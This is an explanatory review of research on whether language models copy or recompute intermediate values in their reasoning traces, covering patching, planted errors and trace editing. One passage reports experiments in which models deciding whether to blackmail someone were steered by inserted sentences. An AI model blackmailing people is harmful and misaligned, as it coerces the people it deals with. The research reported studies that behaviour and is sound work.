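Patching could show more about where the model got its inputs. In a small check with 40 pairs, Shalev Merin replaced the entire state from layer 12 upwards, either at the end of B's equation in the question or at the question's last token. The value the model wrote for B never changed. In the original format, the trace repeats B = 2 + 3, so the model can add the numbers from there.

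The shorter trace, "b = 5, a = 6", leaves out that repetition. With this trace, replacing the state at the end of b's equation in the question changed the value the model wrote for b in 96 percent of pairs. Replacing only the part of that state that encoded the digit at that point, 3 in the example, had the same effect. The model was reading the input from the question and made little use of any value of b already stored there.

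### Answering without a trace

When the model has to answer at once, it can't copy a written sub-answer, so this version lets us study the kind of hidden calculation that recomputation would need. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69 percent of random problems this way. Shalev Merin used problems it solved to test whether the network computes b when it reads b's equation and then passes the result on to the answer.

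The test pairs two problems with the same answer but different sub-answers, such as these:

| Problem | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |

Five tokens lie between b's equation and the last token before the answer. The researcher replaces the states at all five, in every layer, with those from the second problem. If these tokens carry b = 4 on its own, the model should now answer the first problem with 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. As a comparison, the researcher replaces the states at the number that differs between the problems, here the 2 in 3 + 2.

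| States replaced | First number in b's equation differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens after b's equation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The number that differs | 90% | 88% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the predicted answer in 1,000 pairs of each kind. The network evidently does not carry b on its own through the tokens after b's equation. Unlike the clamp, this test replaces whole states, so it doesn't depend on finding the right part of a state.

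The same-answer pairs can't show whether the network carries the finished answer, because both answers are 6. Shalev Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that had different answers but the same first number (the 1 in a = 1 + b). Replacing the five tokens gave the other problem's answer in about 8 percent of pairs, while replacing the number that differed did so in almost 100 percent. Most of the 8 percent came from the equals sign just before the answer. Some information about the answer may therefore be present slightly early, but the result was below the threshold set before the experiment.

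Qwen2.5-7B seems to read the original digits late, in the upper part of its 28 layers, and produce the answer soon afterwards. In the same-answer pairs, replacing the differing number after layer 22 still gave the predicted answer in 70 or 40 percent of pairs, depending on which number it was. After layer 23, the figures were 2 and 1 percent.

The model may never form b as a separate number. Shalev Merin notes that the late reading would also fit a memorised table that goes straight from the three digits to the answer. In that case, a probe or clamp for b could find nothing even though the model had worked out the answer internally. A recomputation of a written value could be just as hard to detect if it took the same kind of shortcut. Patching the original inputs would still reveal it if the researcher patched every copy.

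### How far the evidence for copying extends

The challenge does not affect the main patching result for written values. When Qwen2.5-7B writes the second 5, it takes the value from B = 5, as Kudo and colleagues concluded. Shalev Merin's test of the shorter trace extends this result to a step where the model must calculate with the written value instead of repeating it.

The claim that models have no sub-answer before the trace is less well supported. An accuracy of 50.5 percent can't establish it, and the stricter protocol was inconclusive with a trace. The patching results support the narrower claim that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't rely on such a sub-answer when it writes B in this format.

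The question has a weak influence partly because the trace repeats every equation before using it, so the model rarely needs to look back at the question. When Shalev Merin removed the repetition, the question's numbers strongly affected the next result.

The format also favours copying at the second 5. The model has just written B = 5 and A = 1 + B, and must next replace the letter with the number. Kudo and colleagues also tried 50 randomly generated examples in the prompt instead of three with the same pattern, and the values became readable at the same points, but the model still wrote short equations with single digits. In a word problem, a subtotal may lie hundreds of tokens back and appear in several forms. Even three-digit addition, which researchers have also patched layer by layer, requires the model to get more than one digit right.

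A researcher could look for a smaller contribution from recomputation in the same format by patching B = 2 + 3 in the question and the trace at once, leaving B = 5 unchanged, and recording the probabilities of 5 and of the digit from the other problem after "A = 1 +". If the model only copied, these probabilities should barely change. If it also added the inputs again, the digit from the other problem should become more likely, even when the model still writes 5.

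## Does planting an error change the way the model finds its answer?

Planting an error probably does change how the model finds its answer in at least one case. When GPT-OSS-20B adds two numbers in steps, it uses a written subtotal as long as all copies of it agree. If a researcher changes one copy, the model relies more on other sources. Kang and colleagues, who found this, conclude that the test alters the process it is supposed to measure. If they are right, a low propagation rate after a single edit doesn't show that the model recomputes its results when nobody interferes.

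### Changing a single number

In the study's fixed format, the trace for 111 + 435 splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5 and continues:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the sum twice, once as a conclusion and once in a reminder of what to output, before the model replies to the user.

For each of the three sums and the two statements, Kang and colleagues changed one earlier number that the result should depend on and recorded what the model wrote next. On average, the model wrote the counterfactual number 39.3 percent of the time.

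One of these tests required no arithmetic. The researchers changed the end of the last sum to 541 + 5 = 646 and let the model complete "So the sum is". It wrote 646 about half the time and 546 the other half. Kang and colleagues infer that, in at least half of the cases, the model had determined its answer independently of the trace. That goes too far, because the trace still contained "541 + 5", which is easy to add, so the model could have worked out 546 from it.

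The 39.3 percent average leaves out two steps where the model only has to repeat the subtotal it has just written, as in "511, 511". When the researchers changed the first number, the model copied the wrong value every time, so including these steps would raise the average to about 57 percent.

### When two copies of a subtotal disagree

The subtotal 511 appears twice before the model writes 541, once as the result of a sum and once at the start of the next. Kang and colleagues changed the copies separately and together. In some versions they also changed the 400 from which the subtotal comes. Every edit in the table points to the same wrong result, 641, and the changed numbers are in bold:

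| 435 split into | Sums before the next result | Model wrote 641 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + 400 = **611**, 511 + 30 = | 9.4% |
| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + 400 = 511, **611** + 30 = | 21.1% |
| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + 400 = **611**, **611** + 30 = | 100% |
| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + **500** = 511, 511 + 30 = | 0.0% |
| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + **500** = **611**, 511 + 30 = | 0.4% |
| **500** + 30 + 5 | 111 + **500** = **611**, 511 + 30 = | 19.5% |
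| 400 + 30 + 5 | 111 + **500** = 511, **611** + 30 = | 52.7% |
| **500** + 30 + 5 | 111 + **500** = 511, **611** + 30 = | 58.8% |

When both copies of the subtotal were 611, the model wrote 641 every time, even though the line 111 + 400 = 611 is false and both its left side and the question lead to 541. When both copies were 511, changing the 400 beside them had no effect. So the model used the written subtotal whenever its two copies agreed. If it also recomputed the subtotal, the result did not override the written one.

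When the two copies of the subtotal disagreed, the numbers being added began to affect the answer. Changing only the second copy produced 641 in 21.1 percent of cases, but the same edit produced it in 52.7 percent when the sum before it read 111 + 500 instead of 111 + 400. This fits recomputation from the previous line, since a model that added 111 and 500 again would get 611 and use the second copy. It also fits a model that gives less weight to a subtotal when its equation is false and another copy contradicts it.

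Kang and colleagues argue that, after a disagreement, the model mostly works from the question. The model followed the second copy 21.1 percent of the time when only that copy was wrong, and the rest of the working 19.5 percent of the time when everything except that copy was wrong. They add these two rates from the table to get 40.6 percent, and so attribute most of the other results to a source that comes before the written steps.

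This sum is valid only if each source has the same influence in both versions, and the last line of the table suggests otherwise. The model wrote 641 in 58.8 percent of the cases on that line, so the question and the unedited first copy together can account for at most 41.2 percent. Yet by this sum, the question alone accounts for 59.4 percent. The model may well use the question when the copies disagree, but these numbers don't show how often.

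The model might instead take a vote, like the one among repeated numbers in Gao's example, but with calculations counted too. If every copy and calculation counted equally, two wrong copies would tie with the two calculations that give 541, one from the previous line and one from the question. The copies won every time, so they would have to count for more than the calculations.

Even a weighted vote does not explain the whole table. Changing only the first copy produced 641 in 9.4 percent of cases. Also changing the 400 next to it to 500 made the sum correct (111 + 500 = 611), which should have made the model more likely to use 611, but the rate of 641 fell to 0.4 percent. It rose to 19.5 percent only when the split of 435 also contained 500. A number's weight seems to depend on how well it fits the text around it.

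If the answer comes from a vote, the network computes 541 every time, even in ordinary traces, and the written copies merely outweigh the result. Alternatively, it may compute 541 again only when the copies conflict. The table records only the number the model wrote, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could change both copies to 611 and measure the probability of 541. If that probability stayed well above the probabilities of unrelated numbers, the network would probably still be computing the right result.

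The final answer also depends on whether the earlier results agree. By the time GPT-OSS-20B replies to the user, 546 appears at the end of the last sum and in both statements. When the researchers changed only the last statement, the reply was always 546. When they changed both statements to the same wrong number, the model gave that number 99.2 percent of the time, even though the last sum still ended in 546. This looks more like choosing the most common result than checking the arithmetic. Liu's small models, by contrast, usually copied a wrong final number even when it was the only one changed.

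### What the model writes after an edit

In another experiment, the researchers let the model finish the trace. They planted errors at 12 different positions in each of the 256 additions, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of these by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them:

| Course | By hand (60) | Automatic (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken correction | 73.3% | 66.6% |
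| Error carried through to the answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Steering back with an extra step | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Right answer stated after wrong working | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labelled sample contains only five different additions, so its percentages are rough. The automatic labels cover far more cases, but they count every wrong final answer as an error carried through, whatever its cause. The researchers also adjusted the labelling instructions until Claude's labels matched theirs on 57 of the 60 cases, so the labels may match less often on other cases.

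Punctuation explains why the model made many corrections here but always repeated a wrong subtotal at the start of the next sum in the earlier fixed traces. In those traces, the researchers supplied the comma after the wrong result, so the next thing to write was a number. A model that continues freely can write a question mark instead of the comma. After 112 + 100 = 812, GPT-OSS-20B did this and then worked out 212.

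Kang and colleagues interpret two behaviours, steering back and stating the right answer after wrong working, as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. Together these make up 23.3 percent of the hand-labelled cases and 21.7 percent of the automatically labelled ones. But their example of steering back, 252 + 500 − 325, doesn't require the model to have the answer already. The question was 252 + 175, and 500 − 325 is 175, so the model needed only the 175 from the question to repair the sum, not the total, 427.

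The other kind of case is better evidence. In the working for 148 + 753, a planted error led to a result of 601. The model then wrote "So the sum is 901?" and only afterwards began to recalculate. The wrong steps don't lead to 901, so the model must have derived the correct total from numbers the error hadn't affected. It could have done this long before it wrote the answer, or just as it wrote it.

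The spoken corrections are ambiguous as well. A model may correct 812 because it checks 112 + 100, or because 812 doesn't fit a total it has already computed internally. Kang and colleagues therefore don't treat the 73.3 percent as proof that the model normally reasons through its written steps. They add that an edit can send the trace in a new direction, so what the model does after the edit may be a poor guide to what it would have done without one.

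### Introducing the wrong number at different layers

Changing a token introduces a wrong number at the bottom layer, but activation patching can introduce one at a higher layer. Kang and colleagues did this for the step 511 + 30 = 541. They took the internal state at the subtotal from a run on a sum with a different hundreds digit, such as 111 + 535, and put it into the run on 111 + 435 at one layer.

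Between layers 5 and 19, the patch mostly made the model write the counterfactual result. At lower and higher layers, it mostly wrote the original one. The patch fails at high layers because the subtotal has already been passed to the later tokens.

The failure at low layers is more surprising because the wrong number is available for longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers compare a number with its context, and later layers rely less on it if it doesn't fit. A state patched in at layer 5 or above would avoid this check because it comes from a trace in which 611 was correct.

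The researchers also tested where the result of such a check might be stored. The tokens after the subtotal might compare the numbers in their own early layers, or the network might mark the wrong number in the internal state at that number. The researchers patched every layer up to a certain point instead of one layer at a time. If later tokens made the comparison, the patch should always fail, because the wrong number would now reach them in the early layers. The results instead looked much like those for single layers, which suggests that the mark is in the state at the wrong number and appears around layer 4 or 5.

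But a patched state can contain more than the number at its position. By layer 5, the state at 611 may also include information from the rest of its own trace, such as the 535 in the question. Shalev Merin could read digits from the question in much later states of other models. The patch may succeed because it carries several pieces of information that all support 641. The experiment can't distinguish this from a missed check.

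### Keeping the model's attention fixed

If the model avoids a wrong number by attending to other tokens, it should follow that number more often when its attention can't change. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the attention weights from 20 other additions, both with and without an edit to the trace. They then imposed each set of weights on the model as it completed the same step, 511 + 30, in the 256 edited traces.

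| Attention weights | Counterfactual result |
|---|---|
| The model's own, free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Imposed from other edited traces | 14.7% |
| Imposed from unedited traces | 73.3% |

(The last figure matches the rate of spoken corrections only by coincidence.)

When the model was given the attention weights of an ordinary trace, it followed the wrong subtotal more than three times as often as when the weights could change in response to the edit. This is the strongest evidence that the edit changes how the model finds its answer. On ordinary traces, the model therefore probably gets most of its information for this step from the number at the start of the sum. A test that changed only that number would have put its influence at 21.1 percent.

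Forcing the attention is unnatural because the weights come from sums with different numbers. The weights from edited traces control for this. They also come from sums with different numbers, but they lowered the rate slightly, so using weights from other sums can't alone explain the increase to 73.3 percent.

The control worked less well at other steps. In the first sum, weights from edited traces made the model write random numbers that resembled the right or the wrong result. When the model first stated the final sum, both sets of weights made it follow the edit less often than it did without imposed weights. Kang and colleagues suspect that imposed attention damages the network's mechanisms in general. If so, the original answer would tend to survive because it has more sources. Weights from unedited traces usually raised the rate across the five steps, but the size of the effect at 511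 + 30 is not typical.

The change in attention shows that the model relied less on the edited number, but not that it recomputed the subtotal. The first 511 in these traces was still correct, so the heads could have copied it or added 111 and 400 again. Kang and colleagues found that the changes involved many components and differed from one addition to the next, and they did not identify where the model got the right subtotal.

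### Does the model detect the edit?

Kang and colleagues describe the model as recognising the intervention. To look for an internal sign of this, they used a vector that earlier research had linked to backtracking and that they take to represent doubt. Subtracting the vector from the layer 12 state at the edited number raised the rate at which the model followed the edit from 21.1 to 56.6 percent. Adding it lowered the rate, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect.

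If the model marked edited numbers as doubtful, its states at edited and unedited numbers should differ along the doubt vector. The average difference was small and almost unrelated to that vector. Subtracting an enlarged version of this difference raised the rate only to 30.9 percent. The researchers call these results inconclusive. Reducing doubt evidently makes the model rely more on a number, but editing the number may not have raised doubt in the first place.

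Models are poor at reporting that someone has changed their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of the model in the addition experiments. They edited half of the traces and warned the models of possible edits. Some edits deleted the second half of a trace or replaced the whole trace with another model's. The models' accuracy was generally only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the difference was often not significant. Without a warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

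Napa and colleagues also told the models that one step had changed and asked which. On one set of exam questions, the models located deleted or paraphrased steps less than 10 percent of the time, but they located inserted steps unrelated to the problem between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' traces as to their own, so they seem to respond to text that looks out of place rather than recognise their own writing.

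None of these edits was a wrong number, and a network can react internally to something that the model doesn't report. The results are still compatible with the frequent corrections in the addition traces. A model can reject 112 + 100 = 812 because the sum is wrong, without any sign of tampering. A disagreement between two copies of 511 could also change the attention weights without any such sign, since those weights depend on the states at both positions. The evidence supports the claim that the network reacts to a number that doesn't fit, but not the stronger claim that it detects an edit.

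Experiments outside arithmetic also suggest that an inserted sentence has more effect when it fits its context. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into traces in which models were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences the same model had written in other contexts had little effect on the decision. Sentences the model produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Sentences from elsewhere had no apparent effect on the surrounding text in about a quarter of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for those the model produced at that point.

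These sentences had similar meanings, so the researchers conclude that artificial edits can understate how much a trace influences the outcome. But a decision about blackmail has no correct subtotal for the model to recompute, so recomputation can't explain the small effects there. Those effects show that models can also respond weakly to text they didn't write in tasks other than addition.

Earlier research had found a related problem inside networks. When a researcher disables one component, others can compensate for it, so the disabled component looks unimportant. Kang and colleagues argue that their case goes further, because a small error was enough to cause the switch and the model then relied on different parts of its text. They also cite evidence of the opposite problem, in which changing an internal state activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. That could inflate the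 effects of the patched states and the doubt vector.

### Other prompts, another model and harder problems

Kang and colleagues repeated the single-number edits with two other prompts. One told GPT-OSS-20B to add column by column, starting with the units. The other gave no instructions, and the model stated the sum in its trace without working it out. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At most steps in these tests, the model followed the edit either almost always or almost never, so the even split in the main experiment isn't a general pattern.

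The DeepSeek model followed the edits much more often than GPT-OSS-20B. Kang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model's heavy training on mathematics makes it rely more on its written steps. But its traces also had a different layout. For 204 + 243, it added the hundreds, tens and units separately and then combined them as 400 + 40 + 7. The two models differed in training, prompt and layout, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

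The evidence that the edit changes the process comes almost entirely from the original prompt. Outside that prompt, the researchers repeated only the layer-by-layer patching, and only for one statement of the answer by GPT-OSS-20B when it was given no instructions. Patches in the middle layers were again the most effective. The researchers did not run the patching or the attention test on the DeepSeek model, so we can't tell from its high rate of following edits whether an edit changes how it works.

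Three-digit addition is also unusually easy to solve in another way. Kang and colleagues chose the task because the model might be able to do it without writing out the steps, and the model's replies to the prompt without instructions suggest that it can.

They expect similar effects on harder problems, because a single step is usually much easier than the whole problem. But a model that can't reach the answer from the question alone has fewer alternatives to the planted number than it does in 111 + 435, so it might follow that number more often. A researcher could test this by repeating the attention experiment on problems that the model can't solve without a trace. If ordinary attention weights still made the model follow the error much more often, the side effect would not depend on the model being able to solve the whole problem unaided.

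## When does reusing a written result beat computing it again?

Reusing a written result is the better choice when it is more likely to be right than a fresh calculation. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a written value is right with probability p, a silent recomputation is right with probability r, and the two go wrong independently. If they disagree, the odds favouring the written value are

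p(1 − r) to r(1 − p)

| Step (invented data) | p | r | Only the written value is right | Only the recomputation is right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.392 | 0.012 | About 33 to 1 for the written value |
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.00098 | 0.01998 | About 20 to 1 against it |

A model that always used whichever result was more likely to be correct, the written one or a recomputed one, would copy on hard steps and recompute on easy ones. That resembles Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors spread more on harder tasks, but none of the experiments described so far shows that models compare the two results this way. The same pattern could arise without any comparison if the network often failed to compute a second result on hard steps and had only the written one to use.

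The odds favour the written value whenever p is greater than r, even if the errors are not independent. Dependence only changes the size of the odds. The value of r depends on where the recomputation starts. It would be close to p if the model repeats a single sum such as 604 + 40, but much lower if the model works out a late subtotal from the question alone.

Copying a planted error can therefore result from a sensible habit. If written values in ordinary traces are right 98 percent of the time and recomputation is less reliable, copying gives better results overall, even though it fails whenever a researcher changes a written value.

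### How reliable must a kept result be?

A value that is right 98 percent of the time is still risky in a long calculation. If the calculation depends on 100 such values and a single mistake spoils the answer, the answer will be right only about 13 percent of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how reliable the results have to be. They analyse a program that runs outside the model. It has the model generate one step, checks the result, and keeps it if it passes. If it fails, the model tries again from the last kept result, up to R attempts, after which the program stops. The analysis covers the reuse of text, not what happens inside a network.

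Keeping results helps because a complete restart has to get every part right in the same run. Suppose a task has two parts, and a model solves each one half the time, independently of the other. A single run solves both parts 25 percent of the time, and at least one of two complete runs does so 44 percent of the time. If the program could keep a correct part from either run, it would have both parts 56 percent of the time after two runs.

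Let ρ be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. The chance of completing N steps with every kept result correct is at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N

Here ρ and α are upper limits that must hold at every step the program reaches with correct results so far.

More attempts make it less likely that the program gives up, but they don't make the accepted results more reliable. Suppose that 50 percent of attempts produce a result that the check rejects, 49 percent produce a correct result that it accepts, and 1 percent produce a wrong result that it accepts. Allowing 12 attempts instead of one lowers the chance of giving up from 50 percent to 0.02 percent. But one in 50 accepted results is still wrong, because every attempt goes through the same check.

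For at least a 95 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly, the error rate among accepted results must be below about one in 1,950. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, the check rejects half of all attempts, and one in 5,000 of the results it accepts is wrong. If the program can try each step up to 12 times, its chance of completing all 100 steps correctly is above 95.6 percent. It would need fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit allows 1,200.

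The guarantee requires repeated attempts at a step to be independent, so a rejected attempt must not influence the next one. The check must also cover everything the program passes on. If it tests only the answer to a step but the program also keeps the reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning can still cause errors in later steps. The kept text must contain everything those steps need. The formula describes the worst case, so a system that can repair its mistakes may succeed with a weaker check.

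An ordinary trace meets few of these conditions. Nothing outside the model checks each line, and a wrong line stays in the text even after the model has rejected it.

### Experiments on keeping and retrying

Liu and colleagues also ran experiments with eight reasoning models, but the experiments do not test the guarantee. They combined the MATH500 problems into 250 pairs. When a model had to solve both problems in a single run, it succeeded 8.2 percent of the time on average.

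In another test, the models solved the first problem separately and then continued with the second. Four DeepSeek models produced at least one correct answer to the second problem at these average rates:

| Shown from the first problem | Success on the second problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% |
| Its answer | 57.2% |
| Its reasoning and answer | 58.3% |

The gain of 21 points can't have come from using the first answer in the calculation, because the second problem doesn't depend on the first. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for the gain. It made little difference whether the program selected first answers that matched the official solution or selected the most common answer, as the two methods gave success rates within 1.6 points of each other for every model.

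In the arithmetic experiments, calculating again helped a model greatly on some problems and not at all on others. The models attempted each addition or multiplication 32 times, in base 10 or in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. The DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt and 98 percent in at least one of 32 attempts. It solved none of the base 7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts.

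A low success rate on one attempt doesn't show whether further attempts would help. Picking the right answer from the 32 also requires a reliable check. These were complete written answers, so the results don't measure how often a network succeeds when it recomputes a single value silently.

### Earlier mistakes make later steps less reliable

In the formulas above, earlier errors don't affect reliability. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that reliability falls when the text already contains mistakes.

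In one test, models had a list of 100 common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the new total. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models tested, fell below an even chance within 15 turns, although its first answer was almost always right.

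To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was highest with a fully correct history and fell as the share of wrong totals increased. Even Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters and were nearly perfect after a correct history, became less accurate as the errors increased.

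Each answer is scored against the last written total, even when that total is wrong. If the last written total is 80 but should be 50, and the next value is 10, an answer of 90 counts as right. A model that copied every wrong total and then added correctly would lose no points, so the falling scores point to new mistakes rather than ordinary error propagation.

An answer of 60, the true total, would count as wrong, so some of the decline could come from models that recovered the right total. They probably didn't do this by adding up all the values again, because even the largest models failed to add more than six values in one turn without written steps. But they could have started from a correct total from a few turns earlier.

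Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the pattern in their context, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely. If so, each mistake makes the next written value less likely to be correct, even when the model does not reuse the wrong number.

Reasoning training removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern. They also suggest that deleting the thinking from earlier turns, as the setup did, may have made each turn more independent.

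The researchers also read the models' thinking and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests the models added up the values again from the beginning. But the stable scores don't fit this explanation well, because the paper counts a true total as an error when it follows a wrong one. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the thinking models recalculated the total or updated the written one.

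Other remedies had mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B, which still had the last total and needed nothing older. Telling the Gemma models to check the last total and recalculate it if necessary helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

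### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Recomputing a value protects against an error only if the second calculation doesn't go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gets a step right 98 percent of the time. If it does the step twice and the two attempts are independent, both are wrong in only 1 of 2,500 cases. If the second attempt always repeats the first one's mistakes, both are wrong in 1 of 50 cases, and the model gains nothing by recomputing.

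A planted error is usually one the model would not have made at that point, so recalculating is likely to expose it. The model's own errors tend to occur where the calculation is difficult for it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* shows how different the two cases can be.

The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training traces, they inserted one to four wrong steps. For example, they changed the result of 9872 + 86380 from 96252 to 106252. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models to write the remark and the correction, but not the error.

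To test the models, the researchers cut a trace right after its first error and let the model continue. Some errors came from the program that had made the errors in the training traces. Others came from a second model that had the same starting point as the tested model but had trained only on correct traces. This second model's errors are close to the tested model's own.

| Model and task | Response | Planted errors | Twin model's errors |
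|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | Noticed the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

Unfamiliar kinds of error can't explain the gap. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial ones at the same step. For 95 to 99 percent of the natural errors, at least one artificial error matched exactly. The two kinds of error differed in where they occurred. The program chose steps at random, including many that the model could do easily, while natural errors occurred at steps where a closely related model had just failed.

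The largest drop in the table is for Sudoku, although the researchers had expected the ease of checking a move to help. Checking a move only requires comparing it with the rules, which is much easier than finding one.

Models often noticed an error but failed to fix it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 noticed 78 percent of the twin's errors but corrected only 40 percent, so in 38 percent of cases it pointed out a mistake and then wrote another wrong step. The researchers report that models that noticed an error but failed to correct it almost always repeated the original error. They also report that when Qwen2.5 failed to correct an error on multiplication, it repeated the original error only 25 percent of the time. These two reports are hard to reconcile, because Qwen2.5 had noticed the error in more than half of those failures.

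When a model writes "I made a mistake", its next value isn't necessarily more reliable. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the model learns separate mechanisms for calculating a step and for checking it. It can then detect an error but repeat the same calculation, which produces the same number again.

Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well recomputation protects a model in normal use. The R1 models in Phan and colleagues' study also recovered far more often from planted errors than from their own. But Yee and colleagues saw similar behaviour after both kinds of error in a small sample, so the size of the gap probably depends on the model and the task.

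### Keeping the calculation when the answer is wrong

Another way to measure the value of written work is to change its conclusion and then show the model the calculation or hide it. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, using problems a model had already solved. They added a line with a proposed answer, sometimes with one digit changed, and told the model to review the text. They read its answer after 64, 192 or 512 tokens of review.

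These are the results for Qwen3-8B, without its thinking mode, on 82 MATH500 problems:

| Shown to the model | 64 tokens | 192 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4.9% | 43.9% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answer only | 17.1% | 56.1% | 100% |
| Calculation and wrong answer | 84.1% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Calculation only | 87.8% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Calculation and correct answer | 96.3% | 97.6% | 100% |

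Reusing an old calculation helped when the model had little room to calculate again. With only 64 tokens to write, the model did far better with its old calculation than without it, even when a wrong answer followed that calculation. With 512 tokens, it could solve nearly every problem from scratch.

Part of the gap at 64 tokens arises because the model often didn't finish when it started again from the question. It gave a usable number for only 13 of the 82 problems. Reuse didn't reduce the total amount of text. The original calculation and the short review together took 308 tokens on average (236.5 and 71.5), while solving the problem again with the 512-token limit took 290.4.

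The calculation often contained the correct result, so the model could have copied it from there. Du and colleagues examined this with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. In 59 of its drafts, the calculation did not contain the correct answer as a separate number. The model still solved 41 of these problems when given both the calculation and the wrong answer, and 26 when given only the wrong answer. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the earlier steps, or from the answer written in another form.

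A wrong proposed answer did lower accuracy. After 192 tokens, Gemma 4 E4B was right on all 122 of its MATH500 problems when the proposed answer was correct, but on only 96 when the proposed answer was wrong. After 512 tokens, the difference had shrunk from 21.3 to 4.9 percentage points. On the easier GSM8K problems, a wrong answer lowered the four tested models' accuracy by 0.8 to 7.9 points at 192 tokens.

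In a separate test, Du and colleagues let two models review the text, then removed the proposed answer just before the final reply. With the proposed answer left in, Gemma 4 E4B scored 100 percent on GSM8K when that answer was correct and 95.2 percent when it was wrong. With the answer removed, it scored 97.1 percent in both cases. The original 4.8-point gap seems to have come from copying the old answer at the end, as in Liu's readout experiments, rather than from mistakes in the new calculation.

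All of these problems began with a correct solution, which makes the old calculation unusually useful. Du and colleagues also tested problems where the model's unedited first answer was wrong. Gemma 4 E4B had 71 such problems from GSM8K. After 512 tokens, it solved 47 from the question alone, 47 with its old calculation, and 48 with the calculation and the wrong answer. The old work gave the model no advantage, but didn't prevent it from finding the right answer. The original calculations were limited to 256 tokens, so some of the wrong answers probably came from unfinished work.
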